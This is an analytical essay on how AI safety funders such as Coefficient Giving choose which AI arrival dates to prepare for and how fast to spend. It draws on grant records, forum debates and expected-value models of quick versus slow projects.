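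Oehlsen says this is partly a response to short timelines. But she also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to grow now so that they can use the money well when it comes. That would be a good reason to spend even if powerful AI were 15 years away. Coefficient Giving is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare, where AI timelines matter less. In 2025 its total giving rose by over 50% while its AI safety giving more than doubled, so reasons specific to AI probably explain only part of the growth in its AI safety giving.

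### What date do funders expect?

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, makes the clearest statement about a default in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He had started each of the last few years expecting "on some level" that AI progress would slow down. By March 2026, continued fast progress looked to him like "the default path rather than an aberration". He added in a footnote that this kind of extrapolation can drive bubbles.

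Berger had therefore replaced one informal baseline with a faster one. But assuming that fast progress will continue is different from assuming the fastest forecast. For example, METR's simpler model, from early 2026, also extrapolated from recent trends, and it projected that nearly all AI research would be automated around 2032.

Six months later, Oehlsen wrote that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected, "potentially within the next few years". Her own timelines have also shortened, though she is uncertain about them and thinks most of the organisation's work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer. Neither she nor Berger gives a median date, and "the next few years" could mean 2027 or 2030.

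We can't infer from the other funders' priorities when they expect advanced AI to arrive. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, which would make sense under many timelines. Schmidt Sciences focuses on academic research. The OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people.

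### Do projects have to pay off early?

Claire Zabel leads Coefficient Giving's short-timelines team, which looks for and starts projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon (Coefficient Giving, *Claire Zabel*). A Coefficient Giving job notice lists short timelines as one of four areas of AI work, alongside technical research, governance and capacity building. Oehlsen writes that the other AI teams "hedge across different possible timelines". If the whole organisation planned from a fast forecast, it would have little need for a separate short-timelines team. But the published totals don't show how much of the money goes through that team.

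The lengths of recent grants also suggest a mixture, though only weakly, because funders often give grants for two or three years whatever they think about AI. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, until about 2028, and Epoch AI $68 million over three, until about 2029. Both grants end after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher. Epoch's new grant pays at least 2.7 times as much per year as its previous funding, so Epoch can do more early on as well as later.

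The kind of work a funder supports is more informative about its timelines than the length of its grants. In about May 2026, a Coefficient Giving recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, explained that staff had put more effort into creating new organisations "as our AI timelines shorten", and had closed a call for proposals to make time for this. They did so because nobody had sent good applications for some of the most important work, even though a new organisation has to find a founder and hire people, while an existing team can start work at once.

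A funder can also decide quickly to support work that will take years. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for the institute he founded to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. It has also committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, in its largest AI safety grant so far. Fast approval gives both projects more time, but it doesn't show that Coefficient Giving requires results by 2027.

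Berger's letter also shows that Coefficient Giving values work that is slow to produce results. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a student-run project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group under that name had five fellows. MATS now trains several groups of about 100 people a year, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving still funds this kind of work, and reported in 2026 that it had awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations that help people move into high-impact careers, though not only in AI.

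### Are funders spending everything before AI arrives?

Some people think funders should spend much faster. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether more money will still be useful in 2028 or 2029, and argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. The large funders are not spending as fast as these people want.

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, was approaching the rate of spending it would need to give away its money within their lifetimes. Both are in their early forties, so that could take decades. A year later Berger was preparing for larger budgets in 2027 and 2028. He accepted that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because he would put longer-term growth first if he had to choose. The $1 billion that Oehlsen expected six months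 later shows how quickly the plans changed, but neither Berger nor Oehlsen set a date for spending the last of the money.

The OpenAI Foundation is even further from spending down. It promised at least $1 billion over the coming year across all its causes, which is about 0.7% of its more than $150 billion in assets. *$1 billion is not enough*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this as far too little and points out that a 5% payout, which US law would require if the foundation were technically an endowment, would exceed $7 billion a year. The foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, which may be hard to sell quickly, so the low rate doesn't prove that it expects AI to take a long time.

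Tallinn has the same difficulty. He invests in start-ups, including Anthropic, and gives away the proceeds. In the online discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, he wrote that he can't easily turn his holdings into cash, so this policy "does not work too well" if timelines are very short. He might therefore believe a fast forecast but be unable to act on it.

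Staff time is another limit. According to Coefficient Giving's recruitment post, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually delays tens of millions of dollars in grants by a year. A commenter who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund replied that five established organisations could each use another $10 million straight away. A Coefficient Giving employee declined to discuss specific groups but said that a good organisation may be short of money because, for example, it is waiting for a review or would not use more money well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. A funder that expected its money to be worthless after 2027 would probably lower that standard rather than leave the money unspent.

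### What do they tell the public?

Public messages give more support to the idea that funders use fast forecasts by default. According to the same recruitment post, many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect full automation of AI research "in the next year or two". Coefficient Giving also published a letter to friends and family in which a senior staff member argues that AI could transform the world within years. These statements describe other people's expectations or what could happen, so they are not the funder's forecasts. But a reader who sees only the early dates may take them for the funder's median forecast, just as readers of *AI 2027* took its title for a prediction.

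That title was discussed in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong thread from December 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for decades, said that choosing it had sacrificed later credibility for short-term attention. Kokotajlo answered that his team would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had objected in time. Kokotajlo's first two choices in the team's survey on titles also contained the year 2027, and in hindsight he thought only his third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. His team is not a funder, but donors and grantees read its work, and many people mainly remember the year.

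### When the default was slow

Yudkowsky had started the discussion to make the opposite complaint. He believed that Open Philanthropy had expected AI to arrive much later than was likely, and that this mistake had controlled its funding.

The main evidence was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and now at METR. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, summarises its forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. With the methods of 2020, the central estimate was about 10²⁸ operations if training resembled a human childhood, and 10⁴¹ if it resembled the whole of evolution.

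Those figures differ by a factor of ten trillion, or about 43 doublings. Even if the amount of computation people could afford doubled every year, the smaller figure would be within reach about 43 years before the larger. The median therefore depended heavily on how much weight Cotra gave to each comparison. Yudkowsky thought we could learn little about machines from any of them. One researcher defended the report as the best method available but agreed that its dates were too late, mainly because it left out how AI would speed up research before AI became transformative. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, later included this speedup in a new model, which was working by December 2021, according to someone who helped build it.

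It is too early to be certain that 2052 was wrong. By "transformative", Cotra meant AI that could make the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year, a much more demanding milestone than a Superhuman AI Researcher. One participant, Matthew Barnett, still considered a median around 2050 reasonable for that milestone. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, gave transformative AI even odds by 2060 and at least a 10% chance by 2036. He now gives it more than even odds by about 2031.

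Karnofsky denies that the late median controlled the grants. He writes that he spent a lot of time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained, and that a 10% chance by 2036 was enough to justify urgent work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research supports him by citing a 2016 statement in which Karnofsky called a probability above 10% within 20 years an important reason for giving AI risk such high priority. The statement is better evidence than anyone's memory in 2025 because it dates from the time of the decisions. Shlegeris's organisation depends on the same funder and Yudkowsky's institute had sought money from it, so neither is a neutral judge.

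Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He compared Open Philanthropy to a respectable passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, while others try to get people into lifeboats. He also suspected that researchers had adjusted their work to fit the funder's beliefs. A former grantee recalled that a staff member had refused to reveal a belief to prevent this, but agreed that researchers might have conformed anyway.

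Karnofsky adds that acting on shorter timelines would have made many decisions worse. People with the shortest timelines often wanted more alignment research and less policy work, which he thinks would have been a mistake. Someone with a poor forecast can still choose well if the choice works under many possible timelines.

The dispute is partly about influence and partly about the amount of money. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, blamed limited spending on a shortage of grantmakers and said he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. But Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after staff published a detailed call for proposals and simplified approvals. That suggests staff could have found or encouraged more projects earlier. An organisation that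 expected AI sooner might have hired more grantmakers sooner, but the increase doesn't show that the 2052 median limited their grantmaking.

So even when Open Philanthropy's median forecast was slow, it also planned for AI arriving early, which it considered unlikely but serious enough to fund preparations for.

### Planning from several futures

Other organisations have tried to avoid a single default by describing several futures. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, offers five, from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, each with two possible endings. Policymakers are supposed to test a policy against all of them and look for weaknesses. CFG states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even today's AI will change society as more people use it.

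CFG built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether governments agree on a binding safety treaty. The answers can combine in 512 ways. The researchers removed the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. They name the shared socioeconomic pathways, the stories behind SSP5-8.5, as one of the models for their approach.

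They borrowed a method from climate research but did not compare fast AI forecasts with RCP8.5. Mowshowitz came closer to the criticism of RCP8.5 when he worried that people treat superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline.

A set of scenarios can still mislead readers who assume they are all equally likely. CFG left out a future in which powerful AI is freely available but nobody misuses it on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Scenarios also go out of date. In the plateau scenario, which CFG finished in April 2025, investment dries up and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes that future much less likely than it looked at the time, so a funder who still gave it a fifth of the weight would be giving it too much.

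Researchers can also study a fast forecast without adopting it. In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, brought 25 experts to a conference, Threshold 2030, to discuss how short timelines would affect the economy. Such a conference is useful even if most attendees expect longer timelines.

### How well supported is the idea of a fast default?

Coefficient Giving now expects fast progress by default, and fast forecasts have clearly influenced how much it gives and how quickly it decides. But it isn't planning only for 2027, since its grants run past that year, most of its teams hedge, and it is preparing for larger budgets later. Because it accounts for more than half of the funding expected in 2026, the claim that safety funders in general plan from the fastest forecasts looks wrong, or at least much too strong.

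There is too little evidence about other funders for a firm answer. The amounts given by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, the OpenAI Foundation and donors who give through Longview don't show which forecast dates these funders had in mind. Many people with money from AI companies may soon start donating, and they may expect AI sooner than today's funders do.

Even Coefficient Giving's record is incomplete, because its announcements cover only the grants it made. If grantmakers regularly turned down five-year projects because they expected AI to arrive first, that would be strong evidence that they plan from fast forecasts. A list of rejected proposals with the reasons would answer much of the question, though it would not include researchers who never applied because they assumed nobody would fund slow work.

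## Which arrival dates should safety money be aimed at?

Coefficient Giving pays for some projects that should produce results within months and others that need years, so it has to decide how much to spend on each. A forecast can't settle this by itself. A funder also needs to know how much good a grant would do if AI arrived on a given date, which is the grant's leverage for that date. The value of the grant is then a sum over all the possible dates:

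value = sum of (probability of the date × leverage if AI arrives then)

A funder can aim money at an early arrival date without thinking it likely, just as a town can raise its sea wall against an unlikely flood. But a grant's expected value depends on every possible arrival date, so a grant that would be useless if AI arrived early may still be the best one available.

### Quick work and slow work

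Suppose a funder can choose between two kinds of work. Quick work, such as testing AI systems that companies are about to release, pays off within a year. Slow work, such as training new researchers, takes five years or more. The numbers here are invented:

| Arrival of AI | Probability | Value of quick work | Value of slow work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | 50% | 1 | 1.5 |
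| Late | 30% | 0.2 | 1.5 |

- quick work: 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.16
- slow work: 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.20

More than half the value of quick work comes from early arrival, which has only a 20% chance. Slow work is still worth slightly more overall. The two would be worth the same if the chance of early arrival rose to about 21%, with the middle date staying at 50% and the chance of late arrival falling to match.

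A funder doesn't have to choose only one. The best projects of each kind get money first, so further spending usually achieves less. Suppose results grow with the square root of spending, so that four times the money gives twice the results. The best split then depends on the chance of early arrival:

| Chance of early arrival | Quick work | Slow work | Best share of the budget for quick work |
|---|---|---|---|
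| 10% | 0.88 | 1.35 | 30% |
| 20% | 1.16 | 1.20 | 48% |
| 30% | 1.44 | 1.05 | 65% |

A funder that planned from the early case alone would put everything into quick work, because quick work is worth 3 in that case and the other kind is worth 0. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, the funder would lose about 30% of the value it could have had. If it planned from the middle case alone, it would put 31% into quick work and lose less than 2%, because both kinds of work are worth something if AI arrives then.

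But a central baseline isn't always safe. If quick work were worth 30 instead of 3 in the early case, the funder that planned only from the middle date would also lose about 30%.

### An example from Coefficient Giving

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, applied the same rule to real forecasts in *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), a post on the organisation's blog. Levin argues that we should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, not when AI will reach a certain ability. People have probably made some of those decisions already, and they will make others years after AI can do its own research.

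The estimates of importance come from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, but expected many of the important decisions to come later than that. Levin multiplied each period's importance by a guess at leverage and scaled the results to add up to 100%:

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
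|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The years before 2029 go from the smallest share to the largest, without any change in the forecast.

Levin applies this to someone considering a master's degree in 2027 and 2028 that would make them 40% more effective in each later year until 2036. Using importance alone, the degree scores slightly higher than starting work at once, with 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 points against 60. After the adjustment for leverage, the degree scores 60 points and starting at once scores 87.

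There is little evidence for the multipliers. Levin adapted them from a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff that had asked a slightly different question, and says they may be "totally wrong". This uncertainty hardly matters for the student, because starting work at once is the better choice if leverage before 2029 is above 1.2. It matters more for a budget, because a multiplier of 1.5 would lower the share for the years before 2029 from 44% to 28%.

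This is one employee's exercise, not the policy of the largest funder, but it is an example of giving early dates much more weight than a forecast alone would justify while leaving more than half the weight for later ones.

### Why early dates might deserve extra weight

People who favour early dates usually argue first that safety work will be more neglected if AI arrives soon. If it arrives in 2028, few people beyond those who already work on safety will have had time to help. By 2040, governments and companies may have put far more into the problem. If results rise with the logarithm of total effort, one more researcher adds ten times as much to a field of 1,000 people as to a field of 10,000.

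An early date is also easier to prepare for in detail, because we probably know which companies and countries would be in the lead, roughly what techniques they would use and who would be in office. Someone preparing for 2040 has to guess all of this.

Early arrival is probably also more dangerous, so it may account for much of the total risk even if it is unlikely. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is 40% if AI arrives early, 10% in the middle case and 3% if it arrives late. With the probabilities from the first example, the total risk is 8% + 5% + 0.9% = 13.9%. Early arrival accounts for 58% of that risk, although its probability is only 20%.

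Extra effort doesn't always help more when the risk is higher, though. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve (an S-shape that rises fastest in the middle), the effect of a little more effort is proportional to risk × (1 − risk). This product is 0.24 at a risk of 40% and 0.09 at 10%, but only about 0.05 at 95%. Someone who thinks early arrival almost certainly ends in disaster therefore has a reason to aim money at later arrival dates, when the outcome is still in doubt.

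Another argument is that a funder that prepares for AI to arrive in 2028 can turn to slower projects if it doesn't, but a funder that prepares for 2040 can't recover the lost years if AI arrives in 2028. So it seems best to do the urgent work now and the slow work later.

This only works for projects that can wait. An eight-year project that begins in 2027 is ready in 2035. If the funder waits until 2030 to see whether AI arrives first, the project won't be ready until 2038, which is too late if AI arrives between 2035 and 2038. More money in 2030 may not help much, because a student still needs years to become a senior researcher.

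### Three dates and two kinds of impact

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares three futures, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each one is.

If human-level AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it first. Takeoff will be fast, and governments will be hardly better prepared than they are now. People in AI safety will have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well. If it arrives in 2035, China may have taken the lead or other companies may have overtaken today's leaders, and governments will have had a decade to get used to AI. If it arrives in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead. Takeoff will probably be slower, which may leave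 a long period when people can use human-level AI to help with safety.

Some projects make sense only if AI arrives later. The note's examples include talking to school pupils about AI safety and supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may later win more powerful ones. Building AI safety research in China is also worth more if AI takes longer, partly because China is then more likely to matter.

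MacAskill and Taylor then divide impact in two. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The expected value of the future is the product of two numbers:

expected value = chance of avoiding takeover × value of the future without a takeover

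Suppose the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 80% and the future without one would be worth 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the expected value is 40. Raising the chance by one percentage point adds 0.5, and raising the value of that future by one point adds 0.8. The benefit of preventing a takeover therefore depends on how good the future would be without one. A funder could do more good by reducing a smaller risk in 2035 than a larger one in 2027, if avoiding a takeover in 2035 would lead to a better future.

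### How much better is a 2035 future?

MacAskill and Taylor tried to estimate this by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding a takeover and on the steps before it. Taylor's numbers come first in each cell and MacAskill's second, rounded:

| Condition for a very good future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
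| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| People think well about their values and manage to cooperate | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| Value of the future (the product) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The 2035 result is 1.29 times the 2027 result for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill. The note bases its estimate that the future is worth 30 to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones on these ratios. It also puts the value of the 2035 future 58 to 93% above that of the 2045 one. The 93% looks too high, because Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, which would lower the figure to about 75%.

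These probabilities are all judgements, but we can follow the reasoning behind some of them. For the first row, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead if AI arrives by 2027, and a 50% chance that a tiny group then takes control. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining such a lead, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 ≈ 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding such a takeover. For 2035, China's chance of a lead rises to 30%, while the American figures fall to 55% and 10%, so the total risk is about 20%.

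A reader who doubts that China will catch up, or that Chinese dominance would so often put a tiny group in control, can change those inputs and see how the result changes. The third and fourth rows are harder to challenge because they include so little reasoning. Taylor calls those numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the fourth row.

Unfortunately, most of the result comes from those two rows. With only the first two rows, the 2035 future would be worth just 4 to 6% more than the 2027 one. If Taylor's estimate for good thinking and cooperation in 2035 were 42% instead of 55%, the advantage over 2027 would disappear.

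Taylor's totals are several times higher than MacAskill's, but their estimates support the same conclusion, which is somewhat reassuring. The estimates aren't independent, though, because the two worked on the note together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments. They admit that the same exercise "on a different day" could easily have ranked short timelines highest. They think the numbers matter less than the idea that a funder should ask, before choosing a date, what kind of future it would be saving.

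### Researchers and funders

If a future in which advanced AI arrives in 2035 is worth 30 to 50% more than one in which it arrives in 2027, a project that would cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case has to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think the work of experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now could plausibly be that much more effective in the 2027 case, and recommend that these people focus on short timelines.

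They recommend that funders aim closer to 2035. They think a shortage of skilled people will limit safety work on short timelines more than a shortage of money, and that it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. With more time, organisations can grow, and funders may be able to hire AI systems as researchers, which would be much easier to add than people because funders wouldn't have to find and train each one.

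The AI safety community can also grow over time. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism movement, which supplies many of its people and much of its money, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, the movement would be about two to six times as large after eight years. But governments and other donors would probably spend more by then, so each additional grant might achieve less.

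For trajectory impact, they tentatively favour dates around 2045. They think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives later, so efforts to improve the future are less likely to be wasted. They can't tell whether the future would also be easier to improve, because the safety community would know more but probably have less influence over whoever builds the AI.

Researchers and funders can't be fully separated, because grants pay researchers' salaries. If experienced researchers should prepare for 2027, someone has to pay them. The advice makes more sense for money left over once those researchers have all they can use. It also applies better to a funder with tens of billions of dollars to spend than to the field in 2026, when the largest private funders together expected to give less than $2 billion.

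The probabilities have also changed since January. If a funder's money would do 40% more good with AI arriving in 2035 than in 2027, 2027 is still the better target when it is more than 1.4 times as likely. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, it probably is, at least if nobody slows AI down. Someone who expects AI in the late 2030s would conclude from the same 40% estimate that 2035 is the better target.

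### The case for a broad forecast

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, expects transformative AI later than most of these forecasters do, but he argues mainly against relying on any one date. He gave a median of 2038 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. By "transformative" he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress.

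Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to plan around a narrow range of dates. Even Kokotajlo's forecast was broad at the time. Ord calculated that it gave a 28% chance of AI as good as top human experts arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. By that forecast, a funder that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

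In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin published in August, Ord compares this to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The mayor shouldn't use that uncertainty as a reason to assume the more convenient date. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which would take more than a year to finish.

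Ord therefore supports hedging, or giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments do far too little of this. He worries that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on early arrival, but he isn't sure because it's hard to see all their work.

His main example of slow work is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. More generally, if a project has a chance q of coming too late, it has to be 1 ÷ (1 − q) times as good as one that is sure to be in time:

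- 20% chance of being too late: 1.25 times as good
- 50% chance: twice as good
- 80% chance: five times as good

Some slow projects can easily exceed even the highest of these. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago Ord had to ask a colleague what "AI governance" meant, and the field now employs hundreds of people. But he remembers these projects because they succeeded. A funder should use the average result of slow projects, including failed movements and unread books.

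Ord thinks timelines matter. He guesses that if someone's best plan, ignoring timelines, would pay off in the 2030s, they should switch to a quicker one about half the time. That is a large shift towards quick work, but it would leave many slower plans in place.

Long projects should also be designed differently from short ones. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, today's leading AI companies may have failed, and China may be making its own advanced chips. High unemployment could lead voters to demand limits on AI that seem impossible now. A ten-year project that depends on good relations with one company or administration is therefore fragile, even if ten years turns out to be the right amount of time. Groundwork for an international treaty might become more useful as the politics change.

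### The fear of being too late

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord also says that people may turn down slow projects that are worth the risk because they imagine how foolish they would feel if transformative AI arrived first. His example is spending three and a half years on a book and having transformative AI arrive while the publisher is typesetting it.

A grantmaker could make the same mistake. Suppose a five-year grant is worth 10 if it arrives in time but has a 50% chance of coming too late, while a quick grant is worth 2 either way. The five-year grant is clearly better, with an expected value of 5. But half the time the grantmaker will have to explain to a board why the money achieved nothing, which never happens with the quick grant.

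Ord says no textbook on rationality recommends choosing this way. Decision theorists have a rule for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, which is to minimise the largest possible regret, but it also favours the slow grant here. A funder that chose the slow grant misses out on 2 if AI comes early, while one that chose the quick grant misses out on 8 if AI comes late. A funder afraid of looking foolish counts only the first loss, because people can easily see a failed grant but not one that nobody made.

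### Does quick work keep its value?

The most popular reply to Ord's essay came from Greenblatt, who agreed with much of it but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. Wiblin read it aloud to Ord in the 80,000 Hours interview. Greenblatt gave some of the same reasons as Levin, and added that people think more concretely about problems that are close. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful, and do little harm, if AI takes longer.

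That last claim could change the result of the first example, where quick work is worth only 0.2 if AI arrives late. If it were worth a third of a point, it would tie with slow work, and at 0.6 it would beat slow work by 1.28 to 1.20. So a funder with that forecast would do better with quick work if it kept somewhat more of its value than the example assumes, even if it didn't keep all of it.

How much value short-timelines work keeps if AI arrives later probably depends on the work. Researchers who learn to test today's AI systems will still have useful skills in 2035, and MacAskill and Taylor agree that short-timelines work builds a research community that can later turn to other problems. A safety technique designed for one type of AI may be useless if companies adopt another, and the design behind today's language models is only about nine years old. Ord also fears that if people in AI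 safety keep warning about 2027 and nothing dramatic happens, others will stop listening to them.

Projects that take years are probably less useful if AI arrives early than quick projects are if it arrives late. A half-written book or an unfinished treaty does little good if AI arrives next year, though a training programme may already have produced a few researchers.

Ord accepted nearly all of Greenblatt's points. He said he had perhaps focused too much on the chance that slow work comes too late and too little on the extra leverage of quick work. But he didn't think the points applied to everyone. He thought a safety researcher with good ideas for the next two years should carry on with them, while someone with an even chance of reaching a senior government post by 2035 shouldn't give up that chance for a short-term project that suits them less well. He preferred a portfolio in which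 different people prepare for different dates.

A funder can build that portfolio better than any one researcher, because it can pay for both kinds of work and see what others already support. Greenblatt's advice to "most people" is also compatible with a mixed budget. If four in five researchers follow it and work on short timelines, the best unfunded project may well be one that takes longer to produce results.

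The remaining disagreement is largely about probability. Greenblatt gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years. Ord gives transformative AI, a more demanding milestone, about 20%. Suppose that quick work is worth 3 if AI arrives within five years and 1 if it arrives later, and that a five-year project is worth nothing in the first case and k in the second. The slow project is better if

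k × (1 − q) > 3q + 1 × (1 − q)

where q is the chance of arrival within five years. With Ord's 20%, k has to be more than 1.75. With Greenblatt's 50%, it has to be more than 4. They would therefore disagree about a slow project that does twice as much good as the quick alternative when there is time for both, but either of them should fund one that does ten times as much.

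## How fast should a funder spend when the arrival date is unknown?

Once a funder has decided which arrival dates to prepare for, it still has to decide how much to spend each year. Money it keeps can grow and later fund better-informed grants. But if powerful AI arrives first, the unspent money may be useless for preventing a disaster.

### How much money would be left?

Suppose a funder spends a fixed share s of its remaining money every year, and AI has a fixed chance h of arriving at each year's end if it hasn't arrived already. That chance is called the hazard rate. After n years the funder still has (1−s)^n of its money, and AI arrives at the end of year n with probability h(1−h)^(n−1). Multiplying the two and adding up all the years gives

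expected share unspent at arrival = h(1−s) ÷ (1 − (1−h)(1−s))

| Share spent each year | Unspent at arrival if h = 20% | Unspent at arrival if h = 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 87% | 69% |
| 10% | 64% | 39% |
| 30% | 32% | 14% |
| 50% | 17% | 7% |

AI has about even odds of arriving within three years if the annual hazard rate is 20%, and within ten years if it is 7%. At the 20% rate, a funder that spends a tenth of its remaining money each year should expect to have nearly two-thirds of its initial funds left when AI arrives.

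The formula ignores what the money buys, so it doesn't imply that the funder should spend everything at once, even though that would leave nothing unspent. It also leaves out investment growth, new donors, changes in the hazard rate and anything useful that money could do after AI arrives.

We can add two of these. If each year's results grow with the square root of that year's spending, and money left unspent at arrival is worth nothing, the best share to spend each year is

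s = 1 − (1−h)² × (1+g)

where g is the yearly growth of the investments.

| Investment growth | Best share if h = 20% | Best share if h = 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 14% |
| 5% | 33% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% |
| 15% | 26% | 0.5% |

Expected investment returns hardly affect how fast a funder should spend if AI is probably close, but they matter a lot if it is probably ten years away. In that case, a funder that expects to earn 15% a year should almost stop giving, while one that expects no growth should spend a seventh of its money every year.

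### Two published models

A toy model on the Effective Altruism Forum makes one spending decision per decade. Its funder wants as much money as possible after AI arrives, with each doubling counting equally. But if it has paid for too little safety research by then, everyone dies and the money is worth nothing. The user enters the starting capital, the investment return, and a median and a spread for both the arrival date and the cost of making AI safe. The model gives these rates:

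- median arrival around 2050: about 3% a year at the peak
- median ten years away: 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2%
- median 100 years away: nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year

These rates are low partly because the funder values its leftover money. In an earlier version of the model, the funder cared only about survival and spent much more per decade, sometimes everything it had. So a funder that only wants to prevent a catastrophe shouldn't treat 5% as a ceiling.

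In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a more detailed model to find the spending plan that maximises the chance that AI goes well. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety and spends it on research or on influence over AI developers. Both make the world better prepared, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparation improves. The model weights success at each date by the chance that AI arrives then, and reduces it by 2% for each year of delay, mainly to allow for other catastrophes. A computer then uses a method called optimal control to search for the plan with the highest total across all dates.

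The model has about 40 inputs. Its funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Doubling the research budget makes research progress only 1.23 times as fast, and influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years. Cook chose these numbers after thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030 were roughly:

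| Difficulty (chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022) | Median arrival 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The hard case has the highest spending rate if AI is near and the lowest if it is far off. This is probably because the funder starts on the flat lower part of the S-shaped curve and gains little until it reaches the steep part. With eight years left, it has to spend quickly to get there, but with 20 or more it can let its money grow first.

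Cook and Corlouer estimated that AI safety funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, and concluded that they should spend at least 5%. Their best plan did 39% better than permanently spending 4% a year in the medium case with a median arrival date of 2030, but less than 2% better in the hard case with a median of 2050.

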